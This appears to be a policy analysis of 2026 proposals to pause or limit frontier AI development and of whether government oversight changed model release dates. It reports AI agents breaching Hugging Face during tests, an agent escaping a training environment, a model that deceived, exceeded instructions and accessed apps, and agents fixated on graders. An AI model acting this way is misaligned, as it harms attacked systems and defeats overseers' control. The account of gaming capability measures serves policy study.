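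OpenAI had offered to cooperate within days of the Garante's order against it, so the two could negotiate. An order is much harder to enforce against a company that, like DeepSeek, denies the authority's jurisdiction and has no office in the EU. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so other companies could keep offering them even if its own app were blocked.

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without consent on Musk's social network X, as Berry (2026) reported in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. Indonesia responded by blocking Grok on January 10, Malaysia followed that weekend, and the Philippines later did the same. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the aim was to protect women, children and the public from fake pornographic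 content, according to Nusca (2026) in *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily restrict Grok*.

ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok in late January. Indonesia announced on February 1 that it would also restore access, after X Corp gave "a written commitment containing concrete steps" to prevent misuse. The ministry kept the right to suspend Grok again, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The News reported that xAI told the Philippines it would exclude all pornographic content from the local version.

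These promises, at least as stated publicly, were vaguer than the Garante's nine measures, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether xAI kept them. The EU moved more slowly, opening an investigation in late January without blocking the chatbot.

### Why a test is harder to stop than a service

The Garante and the DMV could suspend a service before settling the full case. Few authorities responsible for frontier models can do this. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, but American officials have to use a law written for another purpose, as they did with export controls against Anthropic.

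Frontier developers also do not need a permit to train or test a model, so there is no permit for an authority to withdraw. Cruise needed one even for testing because it tested on public roads. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company could continue working on its cars under closer supervision. A similar order to an AI developer might allow cybersecurity tests only while staff watched the agents, or only on machines with no physical connection to the internet. But OpenAI's tests were already supposed to be isolated, so someone would have to inspect the test setup.

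A suspension is easy to verify when the service has customers. Anyone in Italy could see that ChatGPT was unavailable, and San Francisco's residents would have noticed a driverless Cruise car. An internal model has no outside users who would notice if it were still running. Even its developer can lose track of what is running, as OpenAI did when it shut down its main research model but overlooked a related version. A regulator could not have discovered the oversight without access to OpenAI's computing systems or a tip from an employee.

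Italy could protect people in Italy because OpenAI was able to identify and block users there while continuing to operate elsewhere. A training run or an internal test has no Italian users to block. To stop either, a government without authority over the company or the data centre would have to threaten the developer's sales in its own market, which might not be enough.

Suspending a service protects its users or, in Cruise's case, other people on the road. Taking ChatGPT offline in July 2026 would have cost OpenAI a great deal of money but would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

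## Proposals to pause or limit frontier development

Halting a model that is not on sale requires intervening during training or internal use. After the July breaches, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower progress, but their proposals leave many of the important decisions to the companies. The main bills in Congress would take some decisions away from the companies, but would restrict releases and construction rather than training and testing.

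The proposals are easiest to compare by what they would stop, what would trigger the halt, who would decide, how anyone would check compliance, and what would end the halt.

| Proposal | What stops | Trigger | Who decides | Check | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | None | Developers, or governments if developers refuse | No method given | After at least six months |
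| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Release | Developer does not take part in federal testing | Energy Department | Access to code, data and weights | Developer complies |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, 2026 | Construction of AI data centres | Passage of the bill | Congress | Visible building sites | Congress passes safeguards |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Progress past an agreed limit | A model reaches the limit | Developers, by agreement | No checker named | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
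| Anthropic's proposed law, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Training ends | Congress | Evaluators inside the company | After 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own rule, November 2026 | The same | The same | Anthropic | The same | After 14 days |

### The 2023 letter and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not agree quickly. Neither happened. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk, who had signed it, founded an AI company the same year.

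*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Amodei compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it overlooks legislators, who might have used six months in 2023 to create a reporting duty that covered the breaches of 2026.

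The institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. Under several of the 2026 proposals, restrictions would also end when developers meet a condition rather than on a fixed date.

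By then, much of the pressure came from inside the companies. In late July, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the workers wanted Washington's help planning a slowdown. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

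Amodei's essay appeared a week later. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

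### Bills that would stop something

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, ten months before the breaches. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

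The bill would bar deployment only by developers that refuse to cooperate. It would not require a model to pass its tests before release, so one with alarming results could still be sold unless Congress passed a stronger law. The department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill restricts only releases, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's tests in July. But it would have let the department ask for information about the model beforehand, which no federal agency could require under Executive Order 14409. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

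A moratorium on data centres would limit frontier development more indirectly, by reducing the supply of computing power. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards for the public. The bill has not become law. In April Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Supporters of these measures have usually been at least as concerned about electricity bills and water as about rogue agents.

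The big advantage of a construction ban is that nobody can secretly build a data centre the size of a small town. Its disadvantage is that it does not affect existing computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from hardware that was already running, and developers regularly find ways to train better models on the same hardware. A ban would probably slow frontier development over several years but have very little effect on tests run next month.

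The bills that followed the breaches have been milder. The Stop Rogue AI Act, for example, would not halt any development. A more ambitious proposal exists so far only in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30. The essay outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole.

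According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants such a law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a defense against lawsuits. Both positions would leave California free to fix its definition of an incident.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants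 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

They used perplexity as a common measure, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appeared.

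Suppose a test passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the reciprocal of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that assigned 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would score about 2.5, and a perfect one would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

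Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in existing laws because it reflects the gains developers keep making with the same amount of computing power, which those thresholds miss. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also use perplexity to forecast a model's strength before they finish training it.

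Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

First, a limit on loss misses whatever a model learns in the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A later model, o3, scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

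OpenAI's own figures make this weakness of a perplexity limit look worse. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet in that time models learned to reason through long problems and act as agents. A perplexity limit might not have affected either advance. Scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would be more useful now, although the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be partly an artefact of measurement.

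Second, Kaplan argues that a developer could make its score worse on purpose without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, it might train less on the kind of text in the test. Even without such manipulation, scores are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, suppose another company's software splits the passage into four tokens and its model gives the passage the same probability of 1/64. That model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8 instead of 4, though it predicts the passage no better. Scoring by character would mostly solve this, but every developer would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of training.

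Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Such training could plausibly teach habits like the July agents' focus on how a grader would judge them.

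These are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed using perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, and a combined measure seems possible.

The more serious gap is that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI gave competitors valuable data to start the discussion, but a developer could accept both of the proposal's principles today without changing its plans.

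### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's proposed speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for safety research and can release it.

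Anthropic calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer absurdly small. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will release six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and the point where AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would bring the total to between 360 and 540 days. Even those totals overstate the delay, because the company's researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

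Still, two weeks could matter if Anthropic used them to test the model properly before relying on its work. The July breaches happened partly because people at OpenAI restarted tests before they understood what had gone wrong. A fixed wait removes one opportunity to rush, although a tired team may still waste the time.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, because its safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

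OpenAI has made a similar voluntary pause, but in response to an incident. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, a decision it said had "a real competitive cost". The company seems to have become more cautious since it restarted its cyber tests in July. The pause also shows that it is practical for OpenAI to stop internal work when it wants to.

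### Pause clauses in company safety policies

A developer's safety policy should already provide for a pause. Anthropic's first such policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors continued.

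Under the February version, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions are met. The first condition was arguably met by September, when Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. In exchange for the weaker commitment, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and a public plan for improving its safeguards.

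In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, mainly because of what it expected from future models. It did not announce an automatic halt. The two slowdown measures came 20 days later, and Amodei described the training delay as something the company had done "proactively". The threshold may well have influenced him, since the waiting period deals with the same danger. But because the policy leaves the company to decide its response after crossing a threshold, outsiders have little idea how it will respond to the next one.

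OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter on paper. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level for a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development, including internal work, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI also decides when the safeguards are good enough. It released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Its 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies' caution therefore depends partly on what their competitors do, which makes business sense but is a poor way to stop a race.

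More recently, OpenAI said in its published principles that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. A later post calls for "slowing frontier development when needed", as The Decoder reported, but also lists an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. OpenAI has shown that it will hold a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither statement gives a measurement that would require it to do so.

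California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a firm commitment to pause in that framework would have some legal force there. A clause that depends on the developer's own judgement would be very hard to enforce, because it would be very hard to break.

### Whether China would pause

At the September hearing on rogue agents, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, raised the most common objection to a pause: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits.

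Ruben Gallego doubted the premise. Liu reported that he asked why a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society.

Gallego is probably right that Beijing would not tolerate agents breaking into Chinese companies, but it could restrict what agents do in public while its laboratories push ahead with training more capable models. Such restrictions might not prevent breaches like those in July, which came from internal tests. His point is a stronger argument for cooperation on safety, where both governments want the same thing, than for expecting a matching pause.

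Amodei accepts much of the objection. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States has a large enough lead to be somewhat cautious, and can protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to include in the annual defence bill. Amodei also welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House arranged in September.

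A six-week delay shortens the American lead by at most six weeks, and by less if the extra work prevents an accident that would have set the company back further. An open-ended halt could eliminate the lead. Ernst's objection is therefore strong against a unilateral halt with no end date, such as a ban that lasts until scientists reach a consensus, but weak against a 14-day wait. Opponents of any limit tend to cite China without saying whether they mean a short delay or an open-ended halt.

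Chip controls also make cooperation harder, because China has less reason to sign an agreement on limits with a country that is openly trying to hold it back. However, the controls might also leave China less able to race. Amodei wants both chip controls and cooperation, and it is not obvious that he can have both.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

OpenAI argues that limits have to be shared, because a cautious developer would otherwise fall behind. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement among the leading developers to hold back better models closely resembles such a restriction. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

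A safety motive is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court rejected the argument, holding that a group of competitors could not decide for itself that competition was unsafe.

To avoid this problem, competitors can jointly ask Congress to impose a limit by statute, which would not depend on an agreement among them. Each company can also publish data and set its own limit, which may be why Kaplan describes labs "individually" using loss to pace themselves. This is legally safer than a joint commitment, though parallel announcements after private talks could still attract a lawsuit. Congress could also write a narrow exemption for government-supervised safety agreements.

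The White House accord that six companies signed in September gives them a politically approved reason to discuss safety standards, but it does not remove the antitrust risk of a joint pause, because a president cannot suspend antitrust law by endorsing an agreement. The accord also does not seem to give the companies permission to hold back products together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

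The law also guards against the danger that a shared limit could protect the companies already at the frontier. They would have less to fear from one another and might want the same limit imposed on newcomers. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's motives may be sincere, as Karpf allows, but the company's financial interest is a good reason to have Congress set the limit and someone else enforce it.

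### How anyone would check

Outsiders would struggle to notice if a company broke a pause on training or internal use. Everyone involved would know that an agreement relying on each company's word would put the most careful developer at a disadvantage.

Amodei mainly proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups such as METR who would have roughly the same access as employees and could report incidents. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. Their access would help them check commitments that leave few traces, such as a promise not to use a new model for certain research, but they would depend on the company's goodwill unless a law guaranteed their position.

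Records of computing use could provide a more systematic check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log all its computing work, including the model and chips involved, the user and the time taken. Auditors would check the logs, and the developer would publish the share of its computing power that went to improving capabilities. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Auditors could also use the logs to check whether a developer had used a new model for research during a waiting period.

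Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect the large cut that Daniel Kokotajlo recommended to the Senate, but less useful for policing a small change.

Auditors would also have to decide which work counts toward the limit. Training a model to find software flaws might be safety research, a product or a new hacking capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. They would exempt some narrow safety work but are willing to drop that exemption if it proves too hard to judge. Companies would lose some legitimate safety research under the limit, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a rule that is harder to evade.

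None of this would be easy in China, where the government is unlikely to let METR staff work inside its leading laboratories. An international agreement would probably have to rely on tracking advanced chips and checking what large clusters of them are used for. Limits on very large training runs would be the easiest to monitor. Research on better methods would be much harder to detect because it can need far fewer chips.

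Kokotajlo suggested a simpler test to senators. If American companies have slowed down, the trend of progress towards automated AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic should bend downwards. He saw no meaningful slowdown by the end of September. Outsiders can watch one trend in the loss curves that both companies have now published, but a flatter curve could also mean that a developer has shifted effort to reinforcement learning.

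## Whether oversight has changed release dates

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which delayed the model's broad release by about two weeks. This is the best-documented case of government oversight changing a frontier model's release date, and it happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Since the attack, OpenAI has delayed one model and cancelled another. The evidence suggests that the attack itself and the company's own tests influenced both decisions more than any letter or hearing did.

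### What would count as an effect

Oversight affects a model's release date if it changes when, or whether, the model comes out. Showing this requires evidence that the developer had a planned date before the oversight event and that the plan changed afterward. It also requires evidence beyond the timing that connects the two, such as an official request or the company's explanation.

The planned release date is often the hardest fact to establish. Developers rarely announce a launch more than a few days ahead, so a planned date tends to become public through a leak or after the company has dropped it.

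Other causes can produce the same delay:

- The company's own tests turn up a problem.
- The model is not finished, or the company lacks the computing power to serve it.
- Another date would be better for sales.
- Executives fear for the company's reputation after an accident.

When a developer delays a release after an accident, it is easy to confuse the effect of oversight with the developer's concern for its reputation, because an accident alarms company executives and legislators at the same time. If OpenAI held a model back because its agents had hacked another company, it might have done so even if no member of Congress had written a letter. The delay would be good evidence that accidents make developers careful, but not that congressional letters do.

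Oversight can also influence developers without any particular event. A developer might test more thoroughly because California can fine it for ignoring its own safety framework, and that effect would be almost impossible to detect from a list of release dates.

### Releases and oversight side by side

Most of the dates below come from the companies' announcements. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, covered Claude Opus 5 by August 9, and a later post described Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as newly released on September 3.

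| Date (2026) | Release or change in access | Disclosure or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic opens Mythos to selected companies | |
| Late April | | White House opposes wider access to Mythos |
| June 2 | | Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and Mythos 5 to partners | |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both models | Commerce Department imposes export controls |
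| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to selected partners | White House offices had asked for a limited launch |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Controls had ended the day before |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | |
| July 21–30 | | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose breaches |
| July 31–August 10 | | First congressional letters |
| By August 9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is out | |
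| September 1 | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is out | |
| September 9 | | Hawley and Blumenthal write to OpenAI |
| Week of September 21 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| September 30 | | Senate hearing on rogue agents |
| November 5 | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber | |
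| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | California sues OpenAI on November 16 |
| By early December | Google's Gemini 4 is out | |

Companies kept releasing models after the letters began. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra three days after sending House Democrats its incomplete answers, and released two more models later that month. The list of releases cannot show whether any of these would have come out sooner without the scrutiny. For the Google and Meta models, it gives only the date by which each was available, with no planned date for comparison.

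### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is the strongest candidate for a launch affected by congressional pressure. On September 28, two days before the Senate hearing, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

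Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back for instructions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. A tendency to exceed instructions is most dangerous in a model designed to work that way.

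The case that political pressure affected the release date rests mainly on timing. Senator Blumenthal had already questioned the release of GPT-6 Astra, and launching a more independent and less honest model a month later would have been very hard to defend to him. Senator Hawley's deadline for documents was October 1. On the day the news broke, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should be required to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that wanted to look careful before a hearing might well have done all this.

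However, September had so many oversight events that the timing of almost any announcement would have looked suspicious. Besides the hearing and the senators' letters, the month included two deadlines for answers, an order from California's governor and a lawsuit. Every day from September 6 on was within three days of one of these events. In addition, the Journal broke the story, so the newspaper and its sources may have chosen the date, not OpenAI.

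OpenAI's tests are a better-supported explanation, since the company named specific faults that a test could detect. On September 22, six days before the news, OpenAI (2026) said in GPT-6 Astra's system card, its public safety report on the model, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed only the new versions or would have failed the old ones too. If it failed only the new ones, Congress could still have contributed by giving OpenAI a reason to make its tests stricter.

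OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release a better model quickly and to delay it. GPT-6 Astra had scored five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a widely used index of model capability, as Willison noted, which was a reason to hurry. But OpenAI was short of computing power. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A shortage makes it easier to accept a delayed launch, but it does not explain why a company would tell the press that its model was deceptive.

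Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI therefore had to worry about losing employees as well as about the senators, who had not issued a subpoena.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Political pressure on OpenAI had probably grown by then, because Democrats had won both houses of Congress and California was preparing its lawsuit or had already filed it. If political pressure had stopped the release of GPT-6.1, it is odd that it did not stop its successor. Better test results are a simpler explanation. But OpenAI would also have been ready to release by November if it had only wanted to avoid a launch in the weeks around the hearing.

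On November 18, OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes these requirements as safeguards the company had strengthened since the July breach. The statement is good evidence that OpenAI's models now come out later than they would have under its old rules, but it does not show that any government caused the delay, because the company set the requirements itself. California had sued OpenAI over its supervision of tests two days before the statement, which gave the company an obvious reason to emphasise its caution.

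OpenAI had planned a release month for GPT-6.1 Astra and changed the plan while Congress was pressing the company for answers. There is no evidence that Congress caused the change. Dated test results and the internal messages about the decision could settle the question, and a House committee could subpoena both in 2027.

### The earlier delay to GPT-6 Astra

An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

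The first part of the delay came from a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the breach, while engineers isolated and tested the training systems. The second came from Astra's abilities. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. As its Preparedness Framework required, the company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security standards.

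Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on August 10, threatening Senate action if they did not act. When OpenAI described its slowdown on August 18, TechSpot questioned how much the threat had influenced the decision. It is unlikely to have had much influence, because OpenAI had announced the Astra delay three days before the letter. That same week, one of its engineers had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

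OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, mostly covered steps the company had already taken. Sanders could have affected how long the remaining restrictions lasted. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold then and restarted on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). But that run was for future versions of Astra, so it did not determine when GPT-6 Astra came out.

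The administration did not claim to have caused the delay either. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". Government testing may still have taken up some of the time. OpenAI said on August 7 that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and it released the model 27 days later, which would fit within the executive order's 30-day window. But there is no public account of officials asking for more time.

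In its August posts, OpenAI attributed the delay to its Preparedness Framework, not to California's SB 53. It had first published the framework in December 2023, before the law existed. At most, SB 53 may have contributed indirectly by making it riskier for OpenAI to ignore the framework.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Officials influenced releases more clearly in the spring and early summer, before the breaches, though companies chose some of that period's limits themselves.

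Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos from the public, though no agency had asked it to. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reported that on April 7 the company gave access to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

The government objected when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection probably slowed the expansion, but outsiders cannot measure the delay without a schedule for the 70 additions.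 The objection also concerned who could use a restricted model, not when the public would get one.

Anthropic released a newer generation of models on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to selected partners. Three days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

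The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. That makes the technique look like a poor reason for a recall, although Anthropic was not a neutral judge.

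On June 26 the Commerce Department eased the controls with a letter that let Mythos 5 return to a small group of approved American organisations but did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could check who was using it. Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days. Both models were already out when the government imposed the controls, so it interrupted access without changing a release date, though the difference may not have mattered much to customers.

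GPT-5.6 comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's launch to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

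OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT‑5.6 but released it as a limited preview on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited preview to the government's request, and the company publicly complained about the restriction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview.

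This evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI never published its planned date for the open launch, so 13 days is an estimate. Its announcement also attributed the phased release to uncertainty about how people might use such a capable model. But OpenAI had little reason to complain publicly about a restriction it would have chosen anyway. A White House official later insisted that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that no permission was required, but this does not rule out that someone asked OpenAI to wait.

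The suspension of Anthropic's models may have made the request harder to refuse, but the same source told Axios that OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release before the suspension.

| Model | What the company chose | What officials asked or ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Access for selected organisations only | No expansion to about 70 more | Length of any delay unknown |
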